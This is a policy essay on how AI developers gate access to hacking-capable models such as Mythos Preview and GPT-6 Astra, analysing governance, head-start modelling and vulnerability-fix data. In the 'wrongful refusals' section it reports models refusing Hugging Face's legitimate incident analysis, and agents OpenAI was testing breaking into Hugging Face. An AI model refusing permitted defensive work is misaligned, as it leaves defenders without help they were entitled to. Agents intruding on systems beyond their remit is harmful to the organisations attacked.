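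The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. Platforms earn money from their users' attention, which gives them an indirect reason to respect users' wishes, but a developer's access decisions also affect people who have never been its customers, such as the patients of a hospital that runs vulnerable software. Klonick saw a threat to equal access when Facebook and Twitter applied special rules to Donald Trump's posts, whereas a developer with access tiers applies different rules to different users on purpose.

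### A working test

Combining the two accounts gives a working test for *de facto governance*, which means setting and applying rules that bind others in practice without a legal mandate to do so. Neither Black nor Klonick proposed this test, and it is not a legal standard. An access decision governs if it meets all four conditions:

- It settles what outsiders can do. Black counts failed attempts as regulation, but a rule that everyone can get around doesn't bind anyone.
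- It follows a standing rule or practice. The rule can be secret or unwritten, as long as the developer applies it across cases and over time.
- It leaves the people affected no close substitute, meaning a tool that does about the same work, at a price they can pay, when they need it.
- It touches interests that public authority normally protects, such as physical safety, essential services or free expression.

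The first condition fails if users can evade the decision, for instance by borrowing an approved account. The third fails if users have a substitute and so don't need to evade the decision. Substitutes appear over time, so a decision that counts as governance in April can stop counting by December.

The table applies the test to five hard cases, two of them hypothetical.

| Decision | Settles what outsiders can do? | Standing rule or practice? | Close substitute? | Publicly protected interest? | Does it govern? |
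|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing at launch | Yes | Yes, a consistent purpose | None known for the full capability | Yes | Yes |
| Delayed release of GPT-2 | Yes, at first | Yes, for one model | From August 2019 | Yes, if OpenAI's fears were sound | Weakly, for six months |
| OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access | Only in part | Doubtful | Several | Possibly fair competition | No |
| Small developer gates a model whose equal is free to download | No | Yes | The free model | Yes | No |
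| Classifier refuses a lawful security tester | Yes | Yes | Depends on the job | Yes | Only for work that needs the strongest models |

### Glasswing and GPT-2

The second condition is the difficult one for Glasswing. Anthropic published no criteria, so there was arguably no rule. But Black's definition accepts a defined purpose in place of a defined standard, and Anthropic's was to give defenders a head start. It kept to that purpose for months while admitting some organisations and turning others away, which is enough to count as a practice.

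*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by a researcher who played a small part in designing Meta's Oversight Board, describes Glasswing as the most robust attempt yet at "meaningful self-governance" for frontier models. But self-governance means that a company binds itself, and the essay concedes that Glasswing had no binding authority to block a launch. It put few limits on Anthropic, but a considerable one on the organisations that wanted Mythos Preview that spring and couldn't have it.

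OpenAI's decision to hold back the full-size GPT-2 stopped counting as governance before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had justified the delay by the risk of misuse, so it could not easily call the decision private business. But in August 2019 two computer-science graduates from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of the full-size model. From then on, OpenAI no longer decided whether outsiders could have a text generator of that kind. Even before August, the decision was a weak example of governance, because most of the people who had to wait lost little by waiting.

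### OpenAI and Cursor

Software developers use Cursor to write code with help from several companies' AI models. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any future models, including Astra. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

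OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI made the decision because it was not confident that SpaceX would follow the terms of service. OpenAI cited two precedents: Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra.

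OpenAI's stated reason for the withdrawal was partly about safety. But OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor, and SpaceX now owns xAI, whose models compete with OpenAI's. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument". Outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

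Cursor seems not to have depended on OpenAI in the way Klonick found that users depend on platforms. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, but by his own figures OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Cursor also offered Anthropic's Claude and models of its own. Developers could still install OpenAI's Codex extension in Cursor or connect Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), although the second option cost extra and didn't cover features such as autocomplete.

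Because there are so many substitutes, the plan fails the third condition. It may also fail the second, since OpenAI was responding to one owner's record. The outcome also looks more like a contract dispute than the application of a rule. OpenAI kept the access in place past the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the deal included stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and gave users of Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, the Astra models after all.

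The answer might have been different if Anthropic and Google had also refused to supply Cursor. A developer with a small share of a customer's traffic on its own has little power over that customer, but several developers following the same rule could leave the customer with no alternative supplier.

### Free models and refused testers

Suppose a small developer runs strict identity checks on users of a model that writes exploits, while an equally good model is free to download. Anyone who fails the checks can download the other model, so the developer doesn't decide who gets the capability. In Black's terms, the developer is still regulating, but ineffectively.

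A free model is a substitute only if people can use it, which can depend on politics as well as on price and quality. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor has since told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models. The committees recommended banning such models from federal systems and work on federal contracts. If the government did so, federal contractors could no longer treat Kimi as a substitute when doing that work, however good it was.

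The second hypothetical case is a security tester who has a client's permission to attack its systems. The tester asks a public model for an exploit, and a classifier blocks the answer under a rule the developer made for all such requests. The block counts as governance even if the classifier was wrong about the tester, just as a city is still governing when it issues a parking fine by mistake.

Whether the rule governs this tester depends on the job. An older model or an ordinary testing tool may be enough for routine work. Other work requires less restricted versions of the strongest models. One company's version might have substituted for the other's, but in late 2026 neither company let individuals apply for access, so a tester working alone could not switch.

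### Reasons to doubt that gates govern

A company's access decision can be lawful and still count as governance. Companies are generally free to choose their customers, and the US Supreme Court recognised that freedom in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* in 1919, except where a company means to create or maintain a monopoly. A developer could argue that a capability gate is a use of that freedom, and that may be right as a matter of law. The platforms Klonick studied also govern lawfully. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives them broad immunity from liability for what users post, and she traces their private systems of rules to the freedom this created.

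The argument from free choice works better as a warning about remedies. A law that made developers serve every customer would abolish capability gates, including good ones. Klonick similarly worried that forcing platforms to apply one set of rules to all users would probably weaken their incentive to moderate well.

The short duration of access restrictions is a more serious reason to doubt that they count as governance. If competitors or open-weight models catch up within months, the developer has only delayed access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But a temporary rule can still govern, as a one-night curfew does, and in security work a delay of months can decide whether the defender or the attacker finds a flaw first. When a substitute does arrive, the developer may already be restricting something better. An organisation that waited for an equal of Mythos Preview would have found Anthropic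 restricting Mythos 5.2. The objection still narrows the claim, because developers govern access only to the strongest capabilities of the moment and lose control of each one as it spreads.

Governments can also overrule developers, as the US government did in 2026, but a developer's decision stands until a government steps in. The decision can still count as governance, just as town councils govern their residents even though a national parliament can overrule them. Klonick described a similar arrangement for online speech, in which platforms sit between the state and the people who speak or publish.

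It also matters which government can overrule the developer. If an American developer refuses access to a hospital in Kenya, the hospital can complain to its own government, but that government has little power over the company. The objection is strongest where the state already takes part in the decision and a refusal is therefore no longer purely private, as with Anthropic's top access tier.

### Duties under the UN Guiding Principles

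A more ambitious claim is that control of a strategic technology brings international duties. One possible basis is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, check for that risk in advance (*due diligence*), and help repair harm it has caused. It should also try to prevent abuses linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to them.

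This applies directly to giving access. If a developer has good reason to think that a security ministry will use its model to break into journalists' phones, then under the Principles it should look into that risk beforehand and act on what it finds, which could well mean refusing access.

The Principles are less help to someone who has been refused access. The official commentary counts omissions as well as actions, so a hospital left out of Glasswing could argue that Anthropic contributed to a later attack by denying the hospital the means to prepare. But the attacker and the maker of the faulty software would be much more direct causes. Anthropic could also reply that each extra user made a leak more likely.

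The Principles cover companies of every size and sector, so strategic control does not trigger the duties. The more severe the possible harm, the more a company should do to prevent it. The Principles create no new legal obligations. At most, then, a developer of cyber-capable models has a heavier version of a responsibility that every company already has.

A developer that took that responsibility seriously would end up governing more, because it would have to make more political judgements. If it wanted to help democratic governments prepare first, it would have to decide which governments qualify, what to do about an ally that starts jailing its opposition, and how to respond if a powerful authoritarian state demanded what its neighbours had received. Even a modest rule, such as serving credible defenders first, depends on who counts as credible. An American company might think of the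 firms that secure its customers' software, while officials in a smaller country might think of their own cybersecurity agency.

### Are developers sovereign?

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) uses the term "frontier-provider sovereignty" for the view that the developers of the most capable models should have privileged authority over AI. Wang argues that the organisation using an AI system should instead have the final say over important actions in its own work, because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. For example, when a law firm's AI agent is about to send a document to an outside expert, the developer can't know whether the firm has approved that expert. Wang argues that a developer with the final say would have "authority without consequence".

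Wang compared public frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and found that they mostly spread responsibility among developers and users. Wang also cites Stanford University figures showing that companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40. These figures make it harder to justify giving developers more authority. The paper also promotes Wang's own system for approving and recording what AI agents do, so Wang has an interest in favoring control by the user.

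However, Wang makes a large exception for decisions about whether to release a model or give it access to dangerous tools, and capability gates fall within that exception. Wang calls strong authority for the developer in these decisions "not only defensible but often necessary", because the developer may be the only one who can see a danger in time.

In security work, the exception removes much of the decision-making that Wang wants to leave to the user. Suppose a bank wants to test an exploit on its own server. Wang's view is that the bank should decide, since it owns the server and would suffer the damage. But if the model refuses to write the exploit, the bank has nothing to approve. The more finely a developer divides access by task and type of user, the more of these ordinary decisions it makes in advance.

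Developers currently make the first decision about access, which stands until someone more powerful changes it. "Sovereignty" is too strong a word for this power, because it normally means final authority, which developers lack as long as governments can overrule them. The word also fits Wang's main example badly. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for technical testing and auditing of frontier models, with release blocked or reversed if a model falls short. If outsiders did the auditing and blocking, developers would have less authority than they have now.

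### Governing is not the same as governing illegitimately

Whether an access decision counts as governance depends on how it affects other people. Its legitimacy is a separate question, which depends on whether the developer had any right to make it, whether it treated people fairly, whether they could challenge the result, and whether anyone better placed could have decided instead.

Klonick called the platforms governors, but she also found their systems "impressively intricate and responsive" and credited them with often resisting governments that wanted posts removed. She objected to unequal access and the lack of direct accountability to users. Someone could likewise accept that Anthropic governed through Glasswing and still think it acted well. Anthropic had a dangerous model and little time, and it isn't obvious that any public body could have vetted the users faster. Giving no one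 access would have left the flaws in place for attackers to find.

A decision can also be wrong without being a form of governance. If OpenAI had used safety as a pretext to weaken a competitor, its plan for Cursor would have been unfair even with all the substitutes available, and competition law would have been the natural source of a remedy.

When an access decision counts as governance, the people it affects can reasonably ask for more than ordinary customers can. If a developer refuses a security firm access to a model and the firm can't get a comparable one elsewhere, the firm has a good claim to know the rule and the reason for the refusal, and to have someone other than the original decision-maker hear its complaint. Cursor had a much weaker claim because it could send 95% of its traffic elsewhere.

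## What gates achieve and who bears the cost

When a developer denies a security firm access to a model, the firm loses a useful tool so that attackers will have to wait for one too. This trade makes sense only if the defenders who do get access can fix their software before attackers get an equally capable model, so that the attackers find less to exploit.

Anthropic argued that Project Glasswing would give the most important defenders a head start until stronger safeguards existed. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic conceded that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview.

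A head start is useful only if the admitted defenders find the flaws, someone writes and tests the fixes, and users install them. If defenders find thousands of flaws but users install few fixes, the gate has protected almost nobody so far. Defenders without access also lose time, possibly more than attackers do.

### A model of who has to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put this race into equations. The preprint compares four policies for a developer that already has a dangerous model:

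- keep it behind controlled access
- give it to selected defenders for a while, then publish the weights
- publish the weights immediately, with safeguards
- publish them immediately, with hardly any safeguards

While a developer restricts a model, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies can try to steal it, build their own or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many scattered organisations and software maintainers, and many of them lack the means to find a substitute for the model.

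Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. The waits follow an exponential distribution, so a group that is still waiting has the same chance of getting a substitute in the next month however long it has waited. Harm rises with the attackers' capability and falls with the defenders'. Commey subtracts the harm from the benefits of access, discounts later years, and adds a one-off penalty for publishing weights, which nobody can take back.

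Under these assumptions, restricting a capability gives sophisticated attackers more time with it than defenders get if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Even then, release isn't necessarily the better policy, because it also equips opportunistic attackers.

Commey calculates how much a release would add to a group's capability by a given date as the model's usefulness to the group times the chance that the group would still have no substitute. If attackers would probably have one by then, release gives them little. But in one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

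In a simplified version of the model, broad release can be better than controlled access if attackers find substitutes for the restricted AI quickly enough. The speed required is usually lower if many independent defenders achieve more together than a few selected ones. But if opportunistic misuse or the permanent harm from release is severe enough, controlled access is better however quickly attackers find substitutes. In the extreme case, where a hostile state already has an equally capable AI, restriction takes nothing away from that state but may still deprive defenders, so only preventing other harms can justify it.

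### Why the waiting period should depend on repairs

Commey's formula for the head start is the part of the model that applies most directly to Glasswing. Let R be the average time an admitted defender needs to put protection in place, and D the average time before attackers get an equal model. If the waiting period has no end date, the defender finishes first with probability D / (D + R). If the developer ends the period after time T, the probability is

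D / (D + R) × (1 − e^(−T/R − T/D)).

Suppose that attackers need six months on average and the developer announces a six-month head start. If defenders take three months to repair their systems, under the formula they have a 63% chance of finishing in time. If they take a year, the chance is 26%. The announced period is the same in both cases, so its length is a poor guide to how much protection it provides. In Commey's own example, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. With a one-year period, defenders have an 11% chance of finishing in time, and extending the period indefinitely would barely raise it.

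Commey therefore wants developers to tie the period to work completed, such as tested patches, protected systems, open-source components covered, and help for organisations that could not otherwise deliver fixes. A developer could cite unfinished repairs to keep the gate closed indefinitely, so Commey proposes that certain events should reopen the decision, including the release of new foreign weights or a failure to deliver promised repairs. The paper would have developers list these events in a release memorandum.

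Several of Commey's assumptions fit the real cases poorly. Commey treats attackers' and defenders' waiting times as independent, but an open-weight release reaches both groups on the same day. Commey also treats access as all or nothing, but a substitute may be good enough to find a flaw and too weak to exploit it. In Commey's staged policy, the waiting period ends when the weights are published, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI moved from selected users to hosted access, which they can still withdraw.

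Commey also ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of illustrative values. Controlled access was the best option in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with narrower ranges for the values and rose to 32% with wider ones. The model can't show whether Glasswing was a good decision, because nobody has the measurements that would require.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a developer has a model that finds serious software flaws, and 1,000 organisations each have software to repair. The developer could offer the model to everyone through its API, but skilled attackers would immediately get around the safeguards. Or it could give access to only some of the organisations, and the rest would have to wait until another company publishes an equally capable open model.

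An organisation with the developer's model needs three months on average to complete its repairs. Attackers can use the open model on the day it appears, but the excluded organisations need three months to set it up and another three to make their repairs.

The two policies can be compared by each organisation's *exposure*, the months in which attackers have a capable model and the organisation has not finished its repairs. Under general release, attackers and defenders get the model at the same time, so every organisation is exposed, for three months on average. Under the gate, an excluded organisation is exposed for six months, starting when the open model appears.

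An admitted organisation is exposed only if it is still making repairs when the open model arrives. If the open model takes six months on average to arrive, the chance of that is 3 / (3 + 6), or one in three. Under the exponential assumption, the remaining repairs would still take three months on average, so the organisation's expected exposure is one month.

The table shows average exposure under the gate across all 1,000 organisations. The gate helps where the figure is below 3.0 months and does harm where it is above.

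| Average delay before an equal open model appears | 20% admitted | 70% admitted | 90% admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.3 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 5.0 months | 2.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 4.9 months | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

If the developer admits 20% of the organisations, the gate does more harm than good even if the open model takes a year to appear, because a longer delay doesn't help the excluded organisations. With a six-month delay, the developer would have to admit 60% of the organisations for the gate's benefits to equal its harms. With a one-year delay, it would still have to admit about 56%.

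The harm comes entirely from the three months that excluded organisations spend setting up the open model. If they could use it as quickly as the attackers, they would be exposed for three months, the same as under general release, and gating could never be the worse option.

The example leaves out two points in favour of the gate. General release would also equip opportunistic attackers, and some organisations matter more than others, because when the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, the fix reaches every customer who installs the update. The "share admitted" should therefore measure how much of the vulnerable software the admitted organisations cover. Glasswing's share was far larger by that measure than by a count of organisations, though nobody has published a figure for it.

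### How long attackers have to wait

Researchers have measured some parts of the real race. They have compared open models with closed ones, and Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws it has found and of those that maintainers have fixed. But Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute
- how long defenders take to get one, and at what cost
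- how long it takes to get from access to working protection
- how much harm would come from attackers whom only a public release would equip
- how much extra defence wider participation would produce
- how often developers' controls block legitimate work, and how long it takes to get an exception

The claim that a gate has prevented attacks therefore still rests on argument, and so does the claim that it has caused any.

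The lag between open and closed models is the best-measured quantity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the strongest open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

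General capability is only a rough guide to hacking skill. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared models on hacking skill specifically. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart. The best open model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on them as closed models released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations.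 The simulated networks also had no active defenders, unlike many real ones.

By October the best open model was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on cyber skills. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open model would have matched it in October or November. AISI warned against this kind of projection because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and its July result did not show whether open models would repeat them.

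A later test supports that caution. AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, a Chinese open model whose weights were released in late July. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits.

All these figures compare release dates, so they don't measure how long an attacker has to wait. Running a large open model takes hardware and skill, so some attackers will need longer. Others may not need an open model, because they can steal a closed one or get past its safeguards.

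Attackers can also gain access to the restricted model itself, and the press has reported unauthorised access to Mythos. If intruders used someone else's account, Anthropic can close it and the head start may largely survive, but if they copied the weights, the head start over anyone with a copy is lost.

Commey counts leaks among the general ways attackers can get a substitute but leaves leaks by selected defenders out of the head-start formula, so the formula makes a gate look somewhat safer than it is. The risk of leaks also complicates the worked example, because each additional organisation gives more defenders access but also gives attackers another place to break in.

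### Flaws found and flaws fixed under Glasswing

Glasswing has produced strong evidence that the restricted model finds software flaws. Anthropic reported that, by 22 May, it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

Mozilla is the best example of this mechanism. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6.

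Most partners have published no comparable count of repairs. The fullest public record covers open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved the first figures in a message to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
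|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of unfixed reported flaws tripled over the same months. The November figures cover all Claude models, so they do not isolate Mythos's contribution.

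In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for making repairs, some fixes appear without a public notice, and the volunteers who maintain the software were overloaded. By November, the 90 days had passed for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 fixes had been for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known fix.

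The overload is a more lasting problem. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Checking the findings is slow too. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 candidates, and they confirmed 94% of the ones they reviewed as real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings to maintainers without this outside check, so some may be false alarms.

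Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records about five months after the launch. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could check the counts against Anthropic's pages. The disagreement over severity matters more than the mismatch in fix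 counts, because it suggests that the headline numbers of dangerous flaws are too high.

A maintainer's fix also doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A waiting period tied to repairs should end when users have installed the fixes, but neither Anthropic's dashboard nor its May update gives installation figures.

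There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these flaws the same organisations would have fixed with only public models, or if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. Customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, so they did not have to rely on volunteer maintainers or go through a formal disclosure process.

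If the shortage is of people who can check and install patches, defenders without access to Mythos Preview lose less than the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities suggests. They still lose something, because by June many Glasswing partners were also using the model to write patches.

### What wrongful refusals cost

A gate can also block a legitimate request from defenders who already have access to a model and need an answer quickly. The clearest reported case followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders to analyse, and first turned to leading models through commercial APIs. The models refused because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, which the safeguards treated as an attempt to attack someone.

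The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also meant that no outside company saw the evidence. So an ungated model helped repair damage done by a gated developer's agents, which had been running with reduced safeguards. The case shows that an open model can be useful to a defender before it matches the most capable models. It doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in, and Commey doesn't claim that.

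Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, and nobody has estimated how much time was lost to the refusals. A single case also can't show how often such refusals happen. OpenAI's tests on GPT-6 Astra show that the public tier rarely writes a proof-of-concept exploit, but not what share of the people requesting one would be defenders. To estimate how much the restrictions hinder defenders, someone would need a sample of real defensive work, the share that each tier blocked, and the time users spent getting an exception or finding another tool.

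Commey suggests two remedies. Operators of critical systems could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or developers could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, with a separate authorisation for each case and a review afterwards. An emergency mode is cheaper for the hospital or power company that needs it, but it gives attackers a new reason to steal a responder's credentials.

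### Who is left outside

Developers do not bear most of these burdens. Controlled access protects their subscription revenue and gives them data on how customers use their models, whether or not it gives defenders more time. Commey concludes that a developer may therefore restrict access more than is best for society. A developer may also restrict access too little, because publishing a model can attract users and hurt competitors while other people suffer from its misuse.

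Smaller defenders are the largest excluded group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also estimated that, for most of the roughly 150 organisations Anthropic invited into Glasswing that month, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so the expansion probably covered a lot of shared software. A local clinic benefits when one of those organisations fixes a program the clinic uses, but it gets no such help with software its own contractor wrote.

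An equally capable open model might not help the clinic much either. Commey notes that the maker of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. The clinic could rent access from a hosting company, but it would have to send that company its code.

Open-source maintainers receive reports of flaws found by a restricted model whether or not they can use it themselves. Each report may reveal a real danger, but it also creates work for someone who is often unpaid. According to Garrity, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, received five findings: three false alarms, one ordinary bug, and one vulnerability. For such a project, help with sorting reports may be more useful than access to the model that writes them. Anthropic has funded some help of this kind.

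Independent researchers who can't run the model can't test the developer's claims about it. They can't tell how often its findings are wrong or whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaws, so they have to rely on the results that the developer and its partners choose to publish.

Foreign public agencies also had to wait. The best-documented case is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, early access to Mythos went mainly to American organisations, although AISI could also test it. IAPP reported that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the European Commission access to its own new model.

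On 1 June, nearly two months after the launch, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic would admit ENISA to Glasswing. The agency still could not start work because the two sides had to negotiate terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source saying that the European side needed a framework for secure access. According to heise online, one issue was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

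ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is no longer excluded. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had access to Mythos 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, citing Reuters, reports that ENISA was testing both models.

For about three months between April and September, ENISA had an offer but no working access, so it would be unfair to count the whole period as a refusal by Anthropic. No public evidence links the delay to an attack, so the harm to Europeans, if any, is unknown. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version, 5.1, which the agency did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

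## Should the rules of access be public?

When a developer refuses a security firm access to a capability, the firm may have failed a requirement it could meet next month, or the developer may distrust the country where the firm works. Without published rules, the firm can only guess the reason. Developers could publish at least five kinds of information about how they restrict access, but some are much riskier to publish than others.

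| Information | Who needs it most | What OpenAI and Anthropic publish |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Anyone trying to predict what a developer will restrict | OpenAI has a cyber threshold; Anthropic's safety framework does not |
| Eligibility criteria for users | Applicants | Detailed evidence for Anthropic's Red Team Access, broad factors for Daybreak |
| Reasons for single decisions | Refused applicants | Reasons for major decisions, such as Astra's Critical rating, but at most general advice on refusals |
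| Counts of applications and refusals | People checking for unequal treatment | OpenAI's rough figure of "thousands" of defenders, which leaves out refusals |
| Uses of withheld models | Governments and the public | Partial accounts in safety reports and posts |

### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides cases without general rules, and later writes a code but keeps it secret. Fuller derived eight requirements from these failures. Rules should be general, published, prospective (made before the conduct they apply to), clear, consistent with each other, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should apply them as announced. Fuller thought a complete failure on any one requirement leaves people with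 no law at all, although no real legal system meets all eight perfectly.

Fuller was writing about states. Among developers' rules, his test applies most directly to eligibility criteria, because applicants have to meet them. In a safety framework, the developer mainly makes rules for itself, and outsiders use those rules to predict what it will do.

Project Glasswing resembled Rex's first attempt, because Anthropic chose organisations without a general rule that anyone else could have applied. The application schemes that followed are far more general, and much of their content is public, but they do worse on some other requirements. OpenAI's scheme isn't fully consistent, because it weighs applicants' value to the wider security ecosystem even though OpenAI promised not to choose defenders centrally. Independent testers also can't comply with the scheme, because they can't apply for less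 restricted versions of the strongest models.

OpenAI published its definition of the Critical cyber threshold more than sixteen months before applying it to Astra, whereas Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it restricted Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and for automated research, but none for hacking.

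The previous version had at least listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic removed the reference without explaining why, and guessed that the company no longer thought such risks likely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill. The policy's changelog up to July records no new cyber threshold. The decision on Mythos may well have been right, and Anthropic describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety, but nobody could have predicted the decision from reading the policy in March.

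Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a clear rule. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April it specified that it meant the pace of progress. In July it clarified the rule again, explaining that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by the same amount, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

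Developers don't always apply their rules as announced. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it reported that one round of evaluations had been three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor. Outsiders know about them only because Anthropic published both the rule and the review.

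### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has attracted the most criticism over the stability requirement. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Semafor quoted a board member who wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

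Anthropic's main reason was that safety depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second justification, which is that crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, and this gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed it.

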